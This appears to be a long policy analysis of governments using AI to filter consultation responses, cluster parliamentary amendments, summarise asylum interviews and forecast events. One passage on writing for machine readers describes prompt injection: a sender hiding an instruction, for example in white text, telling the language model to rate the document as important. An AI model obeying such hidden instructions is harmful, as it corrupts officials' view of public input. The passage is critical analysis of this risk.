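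On this evidence, Consult is still probably about as consistent as a second human coder for common themes. The choice of coder also made little difference to which themes ranked highest. In the benefits consultation, themes that covered at least 5 per cent of answers moved by half a place on average. The evaluators found no difference in accuracy between answers from respondents with and without a disability. When reviewers made changes, they added nearly three times as many themes as they removed, so by their standard Consult missed themes more often than it wrongly assigned them.

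### The water review

Consult's two-hour run on the water review cost £240, or about half a penny for each of the roughly 50,000 responses. The experts spent 22 hours on checks. A typical check took 19 to 23 seconds in the other two consultations, and at that rate they could have checked between 3,400 and 4,200 answers, so people can't have read most of the material at this stage.

The government also reports that Consult agreed with at least one of two expert groups almost 83 per cent of the time, while the groups agreed with each other only 55 per cent of the time. But Consult had two groups it could match, and each expert group had only one. If a third expert group agreed with each of the first two 55 per cent of the time, and with both at once 35 per cent of the time, it would agree with at least one of them 75 per cent of the time (55 + 55 − 35). The F1 scores are the better comparison,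 and they show a much smaller lead for Consult.

The Independent Water Commission (2025), which ran the review, counted 50,114 responses. Only 1,769 arrived through its website, by email or by post. The other 96 per cent came through campaigns run by environmental and activist groups, including 970 that followed a single template. Grouping similar responses saves the most reading on repetitive material like this.

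The Commission used policy experts instead of the tool to analyse each of the long submissions from water companies, regulators and charities that did not follow the questionnaire. This protected the most detailed evidence but favoured organisations that knew how to write such a submission. If an engineer spotted a danger at one treatment works and filled in the web form, the tool processed that response along with all the others.

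### The rare but decisive submission

Suppose the health ministry consults the public on ambulance services and receives 5,000 answers. Only one, from a paramedic, mentions that the company's defibrillators fail in freezing weather. The LLM assigns her answer to "quality of equipment", along with 150 answers about old vehicles and broken radios. The assignment is correct, so a reviewer wouldn't change it, and the answer gets an F1 score of 1. The official then sees that 3 per cent of people mentioned equipment, and moves on to the bigger themes.

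Better accuracy would not save her warning, because the size of a theme shows only how many people raised a subject. A minister needs that count to understand public opinion, but the number of people who report that a defibrillator fails in the cold has no bearing on whether it does. Consult lets officials open the original answers, so anyone who reads all 151 answers about equipment can still find the warning.

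An unusual answer may also fit no theme. In the Scottish consultation, both Consult and the reviewers could mark an answer "Other", meaning that it gave a reason missing from the list. Reviewers did so 793 times and Consult 47 times. In about a third of the cases where reviewers added "Other", they also removed the label "No Reason Given", because they had found a reason where the tool had found no clear one. The true number of new points was smaller than these figures suggest, because reviewers sometimes chose "Other" by mistake or for any negative comment. They also decided later that the tool's original long list had covered most of the new points.

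For the benefits consultation, the evaluators gave a "None of the above" option to the reviewers but not to Consult. Reviewers used it for 4.5 per cent of answers, which the Incubator for AI takes as reassurance that the list of themes missed nothing common. That inference is sound, but 4.5 per cent of the 70,738 answers in that phase is about 3,200 answers. The evaluators also left themes with fewer than 5 per cent of answers out of their test of rankings, because small changes in count would have changed those themes' ranks a lot. On a question with 5,000 answers, a warning given by 200 people would be left out of that test.

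An institution could have people read every answer that fits no theme. If 4.5 per cent again fitted none, a consultation with 50,000 answers would leave 2,250 to read, which would take 75 hours at two minutes each. That is more than three times as long as experts spent checking the water review, but far less than reading all 50,000 would take. These people would not see the paramedic's answer, because it does fit a theme. To find it, the ministry would need a separate search for answers that report a specific danger, however few people mention it.

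The British science department (DSIT) states in its official transparency record for *Consult* that the tool "does not make any policy decisions". But Stokel-Walker argues that once officials use such a tool for consequential decisions, its method of filtering becomes part of how they decide. The paramedic's case supports him. Consult makes no decision about defibrillators, but its filtering keeps the official from learning that there is one to make, so the official doesn't make it either.

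### Amendments and intercepts

A legislature has a different reason to group documents. On 23 September 2015, members of the Italian Senate filed 82,730,460 amendments to a constitutional reform, all generated by an algorithm. The Senate's president rejected almost all of them, because examining them would have blocked parliament for an incalculable time. Even so, staff put them in order within three days, using an early version of the software they now use for all amendments, as the Senato della Repubblica's *L'intelligenza artificiale in Senato* (2025) recounts.

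Similis, the Senate's tool for grouping similar amendments, dates from 2021. It shows amendments with nearly the same wording in the same colour so that staff can schedule them together. *Clustering Similar Amendments at the Italian Senate* (Agnoloni, Marchetti and colleagues, 2022) explains the method. The software reduces each amendment to a list of word counts, leaving out common words such as "the", and compares these lists by the cosine similarity described earlier for document search. Every pair of amendments in a group must have a similarity of at least 0.8.

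To test the tool, committee staff grouped the amendments to two bills by hand. On a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means identical groups, the software scored 0.95 for one bill and 0.71 for the other. Many errors on the second bill involved amendments that looked alike but did different things. For example, "In paragraph 1, letter s, delete number 2" and the same sentence with "number 3" delete different provisions. Without the word "in", they share six of their seven words, so their similarity is 6/7, or 0.86, and the software groups them. "Delete the article" is even harder because the text doesn't include the article's number. Agnoloni and colleagues found that marking such references before the comparison was crucial.

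Comparing meanings instead of words helps only partly. Sajeva, Iannucci and colleagues (2024) tried language models on the harder bill in *Clustering Amendments with Semantic Embeddings*, raising the score from 0.71 to 0.73 and a second measure from 0.35 to 0.59. Their method still did not account for which article an amendment referred to, so it could group identical texts aimed at different articles.

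These errors do limited damage, because the tool's groups are only a proposal. Every amendment stays in the file, and staff must approve the voting order before it goes to senators. A senator also knows which amendments she wrote, so if one is put in the wrong group, she can ask where it went. People who answer a consultation, like the paramedic, can't do this, because nobody tells them which theme their answer was put under.

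Intelligence agencies have even less evidence to rely on. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications for the United States, uses software to identify speakers and translate more than 90 languages. According to an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, this lets analysts triage millions of intercepts and concentrate on the relevant fraction. The agency wants to go further. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves* that the agency's cybersecurity chief expects tasks that take days or weeks to go "much faster".

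Important intercepts are extremely rare in this work. If 20 of a million intercepts matter, and a filter catches 95 per cent of those and wrongly passes one in a thousand of the rest, analysts receive about 1,019 intercepts, of which 19 matter. The filter drops the other 999,000 or so, including one that matters, and a reviewer would have to read about 949,000 of them for a 95 per cent chance of finding it. The senders won't point out the omission, and some of them are trying to cause it. Even a filter that works as designed may also drop an important message because a mistranslation keeps it from matching the analysts' criteria.

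There is still a strong case for triage, because no agency could hire enough linguists to listen to everything. But outsiders can't tell how well it works. The ACLU (2024), an American civil liberties group, complained in a freedom of information request that the public knows little about how these AI applications affect Americans, whose communications the agency often collects along with foreign ones. The agency has good reason not to publish its error rates, because people could use them to avoid attention. Outside reviewers would therefore need security clearance.

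### Writing for the machine reader

Once senders know that software will read their text first, some write for the software. Much of this is harmless. For example, a job applicant copies words from the advertisement into a CV, or a charity answers a consultation under the ministry's headings so that nobody misfiles its points.

The Italian Senate encourages senators to word amendments in ways its software can process easily. Its amendment editor suggests the most correct wording without changing the content. According to the Senato della Repubblica, one purpose is to make the later automatic steps, such as ordering amendments and finding similar ones, work as well as possible. A senator's amendment is then less likely to end up in the wrong group, and staff have fewer errors to fix. The drawback is that the software may handle amendments less well when a senator writes in her own way than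 when she follows the editor's suggestions.

Other senders want to manipulate the filter. A lobby group could write one argument in 50 ways so that it looks like a widespread concern, or describe a self-interested request in the vocabulary of a popular theme. Senators who want to delay a bill already file amendments that differ by a few words. If they changed more words, they could evade a tool that relies on wording. LLMs add a new risk because they may follow instructions in the text they process. A sender can hide an instruction in a document for the model to rate that document as important, which is known as prompt injection. A human reader might never see the instruction if, for example, it is in white type on a white page.

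Deception of this kind also makes the recall figure unreliable. An institution measures recall on past documents, which were written for human readers. If senders then adapt to the filter, the old figure no longer applies to new documents. Publishing the filter's code, as the Incubator for AI does, lets researchers look for flaws, but it also lets a lobby group test its drafts against the filter before sending them. That risk is probably worth taking for consultations, since the public has a right to know how officials treat its views, but it is not worth taking for intercepts.

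### Human filters also drop things

Human readers are a fairer comparison for these tools than a perfect reader would be. Few private secretaries keep a record of the letters they leave out of the minister's box, but where human sorting has been measured, agreement was modest. The two practised groups in the water review agreed 55 per cent of the time, and two reviewers in an earlier trial of Consult chose exactly the same themes for 62 per cent of answers.

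Human teams also take shortcuts. Makinson and colleagues point out that they often draw up their list of themes from a sample of the answers, while Consult uses all of them. If the ministry's analysts read 200 of the 5,000 answers about ambulances, there is a 4 per cent chance that the paramedic's is among them. But in the traditional method, people then read every answer to assign it to a theme, and one of them may well stop at the mention of defibrillators and call a colleague. A tool that replaces this second reading removes a chance to notice something nobody was looking for.

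Another advantage of human filters is that they fail in different ways. Suppose the same warning goes to five offices, and each office's clerk has an 80 per cent chance of passing it on. If the clerks judge independently, all five drop it about three times in 10,000. A shared filter with a recall of 95 per cent is better than any one clerk, but if it drops the warning in one office it will probably drop it in all five, and this happens 500 times in 10,000. This matters more as more of the government's roughly 600 consultations a year go through one tool. The Department for Transport has built its own tool with the Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre, and such duplication may be worth paying for.

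The main advantage of software is that an institution can test it easily. Staff can plant reports they know are important and count how many the filter passes. If it passes all of 59 such reports, the ministry can be 95 per cent confident that its recall for reports of that kind is above 95 per cent, because a filter with a recall of exactly 95 per cent would pass all 59 less than one time in 20. This takes far less work than reading 4,240 discarded reports, and staff can repeat it whenever the model changes. They could test a private secretary the same way, but she might guess which letters were planted.

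Planted reports can only represent dangers that staff have already thought of, which may not include a defibrillator that fails in the cold. To look for other dangers, the ministry can have an experienced reader check a small random sample of discarded reports each week. The sample will miss most single warnings, as the arithmetic above shows, but it can reveal a whole class of reports that the filter drops by mistake.

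## Summarising: errors, omissions and lost doubt

Even if a filter passes on the right document, the official may read only a summary of it. A summary can mislead the official in four ways.

### Four faults of a summary

An invented asylum interview shows all four. An official asks a shopkeeper why he fled his country, and the transcript records this answer:

> Some men came to the shop, in March I think. I did not see their faces, but my neighbour said they were from the militia. They wanted my brother, because he had worked for the election office. They beat me and said they would come back. I went to the police and left my new phone number, which nobody else had. Two days later the men rang me on it. Business was bad by then as well.

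An LLM condenses the answer for the official who will decide the claim:

> The claimant is a shopkeeper whose business was doing badly. In March the militia came looking for his brother, who had worked for the election office. They beat the brother and said they would return.

| Fault | Interview | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| False statement | The men beat the claimant | The men beat his brother |
| Omission | The men rang a number that only the police had | No mention of the police or the call |
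| Shift of emphasis | Bad business is an aside at the end | Bad business comes first |
| Uncertainty absorption | A neighbour said that the men were militia | The men were militia |

The omission probably does the most harm. An asylum claim can depend on whether the police at home would protect the claimant, and the phone call is this man's only evidence that the police were helping his attackers. The shift of emphasis doesn't change any facts, but it makes him look more like someone who left to earn money.

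Uncertainty absorption seems to help him at first, because it makes his story sound firmer. But if the official later reads in the transcript that he never saw the men's faces, the official may think he has changed his account and disbelieve the rest of it.

As with the ambulance file, linking each sentence to its source would help the official catch the false statement and the lost doubt, but not the omission or the shift of emphasis.

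### Uncertainty absorption

James March and Herbert Simon introduced the term "uncertainty absorption" in *Organizations* (1958). It happens when someone draws conclusions from evidence and passes on the conclusions in place of the evidence. In the ambulance case, an inspector might write that crews probably missed their target in two districts, and that the figures for the third were incomplete. An analyst shortens this to "crews missed the target in two of three districts". The minister's briefing then reads "the company is missing its targets". Each writer made a reasonable summary of the text in front of them, but the minister can no longer tell that anyone had doubts.

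A summary can leave out a lot of doubt by stating a conclusion as fact. If the conclusion rests on three independent inferences, each 80 per cent likely to be right, the chance that all three are right is only about 51 per cent (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8).

March and Simon argued that condensing evidence shifts influence to whoever does it. Most information enters an organisation through a few people, such as the inspector who visited the ambulance station. Other members can rarely check what the inspector reports, so they have to judge it by how far they trust the inspector and what they know of the inspector's biases. A junior employee who summarises the evidence for a minister may therefore affect the decision more than an adviser who openly argues for one side.

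They thought organisations could not do without it. A factory's purchasing and production departments can't plan together if each uses its own sales forecast, so the firm adopts one estimate and treats it as fact, even though everyone knows it may be wrong.

When an LLM writes the summaries, this influence passes to the people who choose the model and write the prompt. One prompt may shape thousands of summaries, so its bias recurs in all of them, like the errors of a shared filter. A minister who has worked with an analyst for years may know that she exaggerates costs, and can ring her to ask how sure she is. An official can ask an LLM the same question, but the model generates a new answer, which may not reflect what led to the summary.

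### The asylum summary tool

The Home Office, the British interior ministry, uses such a system on interviews like the shopkeeper's. Its Asylum Case Summarisation tool condenses an interview transcript, which can exceed 50 pages, for the official who decides the claim. According to the Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025), the tool is meant to reduce the mental load on decision-makers and help them familiarise or refamiliarise themselves with a case more quickly. The ministry has not published the prompt. *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, a report by the Open Rights Group, a British digital rights organisation, identifies the model as OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in 2024.

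The ministry tested the tool in two of its decision-making units, in two eight-week phases. In May and June 2024, 60 decision-makers used the tool and 15 worked without it. In September and October, 45 used it and 15 did not. They logged 334 cases with the tool and 95 without. Reviewing a transcript took 23 minutes less on average with the tool, a reduction of 32 per cent, which implies that a review took about 72 minutes without the tool and 49 with it.

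The pilot had a comparison group, so its results are better evidence than a survey that asks people to guess how much time they saved. But participants reported their own times, and the Home Office chose the two units because they were available. Some users said they saved very little time because the summaries did not show where in the transcript each statement came from. The designers had left out source references to keep the pilot technically simple.

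Only 26 users answered the survey after the first phase. Six answered after the second, but the ministry excluded their replies. Seventy-seven per cent said that the summary helped them understand the case quickly and 65 per cent wanted to keep using the tool, but only 42 per cent said that it gave them the right amount of information. The ministry reports that 23 per cent were not fully confident in the summaries. With 26 respondents, those shares would be 20, 17, 11 and six people.

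Technical specialists read all the summaries before any decision-maker saw them, and removed 9 per cent because they were inaccurate or lacked information. When a member of parliament later asked about the error rates of AI tools in asylum work, the minister for border security and asylum gave the pilot's figures of 9 and 23 per cent (Norris 2026, *Asylum*, written answer of 20 April).

### Why the pilot could hardly have found harm

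The Home Office also concluded that the tool had neither improved nor harmed the quality of decisions. Assessors reviewed a sample of decisions from both groups and upheld a similar share in each, but the pilot could have detected only a very large effect.

The specialists had already removed the worst summaries, so the pilot tested the tool together with a full human check. Its result does not apply to a service without that check.

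The groups were also too small. The evaluation does not give the number of decisions in the sample. Suppose that assessors had reviewed every logged case, and that 54 per cent of decisions made without the tool were satisfactory. The standard error of the difference between the two groups would be

√(0.54 × 0.46 × (1/334 + 1/95)) ≈ 0.058

A study has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference about 2.8 times as large as its standard error. Here that difference is 16 percentage points, so the share of satisfactory decisions would have had to fall from 54 to 38 per cent for the study to have that chance of detecting the fall. If assessors reviewed only one case in ten, the share would have had to fall by about 50 points, to almost zero.

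The expected harm is much smaller than that. If 5 per cent of the remaining summaries lacked a decisive fact, and half of those led to a bad decision, quality would fall by 2.5 points. The ministry would have needed more than 6,000 cases in each group to detect a fall of that size reliably.

The measure of quality was also unreliable. The 54 per cent figure, for the year to October 2025, comes from *An inspection of asylum casework* (Tuckett, 2026), a report by the independent inspector of borders and immigration. The Home Office calculated 62 per cent for the same period, and the inspectors could not reconcile the two figures. When senior caseworkers checked the assessors' reviews of decisions, they found only 38 per cent of the reviews satisfactory. Such errors can make a real change look smaller. If assessors misjudge one in five good decisions and one in five bad ones, a true fall of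 16 points looks like a fall of less than 10.

The ministry gives two further reassurances, both weak. The first is that no assessor mentioned the tool when giving reasons for rejecting a decision. But if an official overlooked the shopkeeper's phone call because it was missing from the summary, an assessor would probably write that the official failed to consider a material fact, just as if there had been no summary. The second is that none of the 11 users interviewed felt that the summaries had influenced their decisions. But they could not have noticed the effect of a missing fact unless they had found that fact in the transcript.

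Outsiders have not been able to settle the matter because the Home Office refused a request for more information about the evaluation. Britain's information regulator, the ICO, found in *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026) that the Home Office was entitled to refuse.

### The rollout and its 203 checks

The tool became available to all asylum caseworkers in April 2026. Between then and July, specialists inside the Home Office checked 203 summaries. Illingworth's article *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (2026), published in his newsletter Slow AI, reports that 139 passed and 45 failed, citing the ministry's answers to freedom of information requests. The other 19 have no published result. Summaries that fail or that a checker flags go to a second review, where 30 of 56 failed.

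The Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* gives the same failure figures from the campaigners' report. The Open Rights Group says 22 per cent of summaries were unfit after the first review and 15 per cent after the second, and calls both rates significantly higher than the 9 per cent found in the pilot. If the 203 summaries were a random sample, the true rate would probably be between 16 and 28 per cent based on the first review, and between 10 and 20 per cent based on the second.

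These rates are bad, but they don't prove that the tool got worse, because the ministry changed the test. In the pilot, specialists rejected a summary if it was inaccurate or lacked information. The new marking form has five criteria, but a summary can fail on only two of them. According to the ministry's answer, which Illingworth quotes, a summary fails if specialists judge it "not useful as a case-orientation aid" or give it 2 or less for consistency, meaning agreement with the facts in the interview. Specialists also score relevance, which covers whether the summary left out the most important facts, but a low relevance score does not fail the summary.

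Suppose somebody corrects the shopkeeper's summary to say that the men beat him, not his brother, and that the neighbour identified them as militia. Every sentence now agrees with the interview, and the summary gives the official a fair idea of the case. It can pass even though it leaves out the phone call. A strict specialist might still fail it by calling it useless without the call, but the form doesn't require that.

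Omissions could be common even if the tool rarely drops any particular fact. If an interview contains five decisive facts and the tool keeps each one 97 per cent of the time, independently of the others, 14 per cent (1 − 0.97⁵) of summaries will lack at least one. The Home Office could publish its existing relevance scores, which would show how often the specialists found such omissions.

The Open Rights Group also complains that the ministry checked only 0.3 per cent of summaries. The ministry has not disclosed how many summaries it produced, so this percentage is based on an estimate of 70,000 cases over four months, calculated from the ministry's average of 17,515 a month. The estimate looks high, because Tuckett reports that the whole queue of undecided claims fell below 50,000 in November 2025. In any case, the precision of an error rate depends much more on how many summaries people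 check than on what share of the total they check. A random sample of 203 is large enough to show that the tool has a serious problem.

But it is far too small to protect claimants. In the pilot, specialists stopped the faulty summaries before anyone used them, and now nearly all of them get through. Caseworkers can report a bad summary to an inbox, which received seven reports in four months. Even if the tool produced only 7,000 summaries in that time, a tenth of the estimate, a 15 per cent failure rate would mean more than 1,000 were unfit. Caseworkers may have noticed some of these and ignored them without telling the ministry, which then can't learn from the faults.

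The claimant is the person most likely to spot a fault in the summary. The shopkeeper, for example, would notice at once that the phone call was missing. However, Illingworth points out that claimants may not see the summary, although they may correct the record of their interview. Anna Turley, who replaced Norris as minister, wrote in August 2026 that asylum seekers are "not specifically told" about the use of AI in their claims. According to a legal opinion that the Open Rights Group commissioned, the arrangement is probably unlawful.

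Norris (2026) was asked in April how the department kept inaccurate or incomplete summaries from reaching caseworkers. In *Asylum*, a second written answer, he replied that the tool cannot decide a claim and that decision-makers must read all the evidence. He added that quality checks cover whether officials considered every document submitted in support of a claim. None of this stops a faulty summary from reaching a caseworker. Norris is in effect arguing that a faulty summary does no harm, because the caseworker reads the transcript anyway.

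### Does the summary replace reading?

Ministers therefore claim both that the tool saves 23 minutes of reviewing the transcript and that officials still read every document. Illingworth argues that these claims conflict, because the tool saves time only to the extent that the summary replaces the transcript.

Both can be true in the same case. An official may interview a claimant, work on other cases for a month and then need to recall the interview before writing the decision. If a summary saves the official from rereading the transcript, it hasn't replaced a first reading. The evaluation partly supports this explanation, because it describes the tool as helping users refamiliarise themselves with a case, and users said the summary worked as a refresher. People may also read a long transcript faster when they already know what it is about.

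But the pilot measured only time, so its results don't show whether officials read everything faster or read less. Without the tool, a review took about 72 minutes, enough for 36 pages at two minutes a page. If an official with the tool spends five of the 49 minutes on the summary, 44 remain, enough for 22 pages at the same speed. The official must either read much faster or skip some pages. The ministry could check by recording which pages officials open and for how long.

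Officials in the asylum service are likely to skip pages and treat the summary as enough, because they are under pressure to decide more cases. In a survey by Tuckett's inspectorate, 84 per cent of decision-makers said that senior managers put quantity before quality. The ministry raised its productivity targets in July 2025, when none of the main units was meeting its quality target.

Reading the full transcript would not remove the risk either. An official who has just read in the summary that the shopkeeper's business was failing may look for money troubles in the transcript and pass quickly over the phone call. Caseworkers also don't have to verify AI output against the source material, according to the Open Rights Group's June 2026 briefing *AI in Asylum Decisions*. This is compatible with the minister's reply, because a person can read both documents without comparing them.

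There is still a good argument for a summary that officials use only to find their way around a case. Human decisions in this service are often poor. Tuckett's inspectors found from the case files that officials had recorded and assessed relevant facts badly, and decision-makers typically leave the job after about 11 months. A new official who inherits a 50-page interview may well understand it better after reading one page of orientation. But the summary needs source references so that the official can find the passages that matter.

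The national figures do not show whether the tool has helped. The Open Rights Group calculates that officials made about 42 per cent fewer first decisions a month on average since April 2026 than in the same period of 2025, and that the average time from interview to decision was 29 per cent longer. These figures make a large gain in speed seem unlikely. However, the number of people waiting for a first decision halved in the year to June, according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026), so officials had fewer claims left to decide. Appeals rose sharply, which could reflect worse decisions, more refusals or the large number of earlier decisions.

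### The companion search tool

To decide the shopkeeper's claim, the official also needs to know whether militias in his country attack election workers and their families. The Home Office publishes notes on conditions in each country, and its Asylum Policy Search tool finds and summarises the relevant ones when officials type in a question. In a pilot from October to December 2024, 50 decision-makers used the tool and logged 270 cases, while 30 worked without it and logged 214. Users saved an average of 37 minutes per case, 12 before the interview and 25 while writing the decision.

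This tool is easier to check than the summary tool because it gives references, and its designers intended that officials would have to open the full country note. Users said the information and references were sufficient for 82 per cent of queries. However, only just over half of the 39 survey respondents wanted to keep using the tool, and some saw no advantage over searching the notes directly.

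The particular risk here is repeated uncertainty absorption. The Open Rights Group's *Automating the hostile environment* points out that country notes are themselves summaries, so the tool produces "summaries of summaries". Suppose a local charity reports two attacks on election workers' families and says it could not visit the north of the country. The country note may mention "isolated attacks", and the tool may then tell the official that such families are not generally at risk. The official can check the tool's summary against the country note, but the note has already left out the charity's warning about the north.

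The ministry gave this tool to all decision-makers in July 2025. Norris told parliament in April 2026 that specialists were still testing it, but Turley confirmed in August that the testing had stopped. The Open Rights Group found no quality control for the text it generates. Bot Mutiny reports that the inspectorate told WIRED it had earlier found that the "effectiveness and reliability" of one of the tools "were varied". The inspectorate almost certainly meant this tool, because the summary tool had not yet gone live when the inspectors did their work.

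In July 2026 a judge accused the Home Office of relying on a document that AI had invented when it refused a Moroccan woman and her child. Nobody has shown that either asylum tool was the source. The Home Office told WIRED that trained caseworkers make all asylum decisions, that they cannot use the tools in isolation, and that it will publish updated evaluations of the rollout.

### What other tests of summaries found

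The best-known comparison of human and machine summaries in government is now mostly of historical interest. In early 2024 the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), a financial regulator, had staff and an LLM summarise the same five submissions to a parliamentary inquiry. Assessors who did not know which summaries were which gave the human ones 81 per cent of the available points and the LLM's 47 per cent. They thought the LLM's summaries might create extra work because somebody would have to check them against the originals.

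The model was Meta's Llama 2, from 2023, which could take in only about 3,000 words, far less than current models. By late 2024, in the small observed test at the Department for Business and Trade, people who summarised reports with Copilot scored higher for accuracy than those who worked without it. Safaei and Longo, in *The End of the Policy Analyst?*, also tested older software. Panels of retired senior public servants evaluated briefing notes written by people, by software, and by software with human editing. The software could not produce useful notes alone, but the evaluators thought its drafts might help human analysts. Neither this test nor the Llama 2 test is a good guide to what a 2026 model can do.

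But better models don't necessarily preserve doubt. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten LLMs with the original scientific texts. It looked for conclusions broader than those in the original, such as "the treatment is effective" where the researchers had written that it was effective in the patients they studied. Broadening a conclusion in this way is uncertainty absorption, because it replaces evidence about a particular group with a claim about everybody.

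The worst models, including GPT-4o, overgeneralised in 26 to 73 per cent of cases. In a direct comparison, the odds of a broad generalisation were nearly five times as high in LLM summaries as in human ones. If 10 per cent of human summaries had this fault, odds five times as high would mean that about 36 per cent of LLM summaries had it. Newer models tended to do worse than older ones, and asking a model to avoid inaccuracies made overgeneralisation more likely.

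These rates come from scientific articles, so they can't be carried over to asylum interviews, and they predate the models of 2026. The result still matters for the Home Office, because the Open Rights Group identifies GPT-4o as the model behind the Home Office's tools, and because an instruction to be accurate is the obvious remedy. A more specific instruction may work better, such as requiring the summary to name the source of anything the speaker did not witness, but the Home Office would need to test that too.

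In *Evaluating Gender Bias in Large Language Models in Long-Term Care*, Sam Rickman (2025) of the London School of Economics measured how much the emphasis of LLM summaries shifts with a person's gender. He took the care records of 617 older people from a London local authority, made a copy of each with the person's gender reversed, and had LLMs summarise both versions. The versions were otherwise identical, so any consistent difference between the summaries had to come from the model's treatment of gender.

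Google's Gemma model described men's health problems more directly than women's and played down women's needs more often. One pair of summaries described the man as having a complex medical history and poor mobility, and the woman as independent despite her limitations. A social worker who read only the summaries might give the man more help, although neither contained an obvious error. Meta's Llama 3 showed no gender difference on any of Rickman's measures, so the bias depends on the model. An institution can therefore test for it before choosing a model.

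The same method would fill a gap in the Home Office's evidence. According to the Home Office's evaluation, the pilot was too small to test for different outcomes across all groups of claimants. A swap test needs far fewer cases, because each transcript is paired with an altered copy of itself. Staff could change only the shopkeeper's gender and check whether just one of the two summaries mentions the phone call. Nationality is harder to swap, because the names of places and parties would have to change too.

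The ministry will soon have a reason to run such tests, because the tools will probably have to move to another model. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI told WIRED that it will retire GPT-4 in January. The new model may summarise better, but the pilot and the 203 checks measured the old one. Specialists could first list the decisive facts in a few hundred old transcripts, then count how many each candidate model leaves out.

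## Forecasting: accuracy, and when a forecast helps a decision

An official can't check a forecast against the record the way they can check a summary, so they have to rely largely on how the system's earlier forecasts turned out. Those results are useful only if someone scored them properly and the earlier questions resembled the current one.

### Scoring a probability

A probability forecast gives the probability, between 0 and 1, that an event will happen by a stated date, as in "There is a 0.7 chance that the ambulance company misses its response target in January." "The ambulance company may struggle this winter" is not a probability forecast, because nobody could later say whether it was right.

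Even so, one outcome is weak evidence of how good a forecast was, since a 0.7 probability that the company will miss its target leaves a 0.3 probability that it will meet it. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a forecaster is well calibrated, events given a probability of 0.7 happen about 70 per cent of the time, and events given 0.2 happen about 20 per cent of the time.

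The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score. For each forecast, take the difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't) and square it. The score is the average of these squares, so lower is better. Here are three invented forecasts about the ambulance company:

| Event | Forecast | Outcome | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| It misses its January target | 0.9 | 1 | 0.01 |
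| Its paramedics strike | 0.6 | 0 | 0.36 |
| It asks for more money | 0.2 | 0 | 0.04 |

The Brier score is 0.41 / 3, or 0.137. Someone who answered 0.5 every time would score 0.25. Squaring the errors penalises confident mistakes heavily. A forecast of 0.9 for the strike would have had a squared error of 0.81.

A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated and still be little help. Suppose the ambulances miss their target in 30 weeks out of 100. A forecaster who gives a probability of 0.3 every week is well calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.21, but can't tell a bad week from a good one. Another forecaster says 0.6 in 40 of the weeks, and the ambulances miss their target in 24 of them. In the other 60 weeks this forecaster says 0.1, and they miss it in 6. These forecasts are also well calibrated, but they have a better Brier score of 0.15 and show the ministry which weeks carry a higher risk.

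Calibration is the easier of the two to fix. If events given a probability of 0.9 have happened only 80 per cent of the time, software can replace 0.9 with 0.8. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a synthesis of analyses by the forecasting website Metaculus, reports that such a correction improved AI systems' Brier scores by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions. The correction requires many past forecasts on similar events, and it can't help a forecaster who gives every event a probability of 0.3.

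### The cost-loss rule

Suppose the ministry can pay for a standby ambulance crew at cost C, which prevents a loss L if demand surges. Paying costs C whatever happens. Not paying costs L with probability p, or pL on average. The ministry should therefore pay when pL is greater than C, which means when

p > C / L

If C is 1 and L is 10, the threshold is 0.1. The ministry would hire a crew at a forecast of 0.3, so new information that raises the forecast to 0.6 doesn't change its decision. If the forecast instead rises from 0.05 to 0.15, the ministry hires a crew it would otherwise have gone without, and saves a net 9 if the surge comes.

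The Brier score ranks these two cases in the opposite order. Forecasting q when the true probability is p worsens the expected score by (q − p)². A forecast of 0.3 when the truth is 0.6 worsens it by 0.09, while a forecast of 0.05 when the truth is 0.15 worsens it by only 0.01. Yet the larger error does no harm here, while the smaller one leaves the ministry without a crew. Over 100 such weeks, the ministry loses 150 to surges when it could have spent 100 on crews.

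An institution that compares forecasting systems only by Brier score may buy the wrong one. A better test is to apply each system's forecasts to past decisions and add up the resulting costs and losses.

The rule is also a reason to ask for probabilities instead of alerts. In a remote district where a standby crew costs 5, the threshold is 0.5. If the forecast is 0.3, the city should hire a crew but the remote district should not. If the software sends both of them the message "surge likely", whoever set the alert has chosen a threshold for them, and neither can see the probability it needs to make its own decision.

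Real decisions don't fit the rule perfectly. If the standby crew prevents only half the loss, the threshold doubles to 0.2. The ministry also has to express wages and deaths in the same unit, which no forecaster can do for it. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, suggests that working out how to use forecasts may now be a bigger challenge than making them accurate.

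### AI forecasters against people

AI systems built on LLMs overtook the general public first. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that the median member of the public fell from second place to 22nd by October 2025 on ForecastBench, a running test by the Forecasting Research Institute. Superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments, were harder to overtake. An earlier update from the institute, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, put them 0.017 Brier points ahead and extrapolated that AI would match them in November 2026.

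In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were already statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from a company called Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for current information, collects forecasts from several models and has another LLM weigh their reasoning. The test for a difference between this system and the superforecasters gave a p-value of 0.41, meaning that chance alone would often produce a gap at least that large. The p-values for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16, so the case for parity is weaker for those systems.

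Half of the overall score comes from "dataset" questions, which software generates from series such as share prices and economic statistics. The other half comes from "market" questions, which the institute takes from prediction markets and forecasting websites. AI systems matched superforecasters on dataset questions in May. Market questions more often concern one-off events. In July, Cassi's system became the first to rank above the superforecasters on market questions too.

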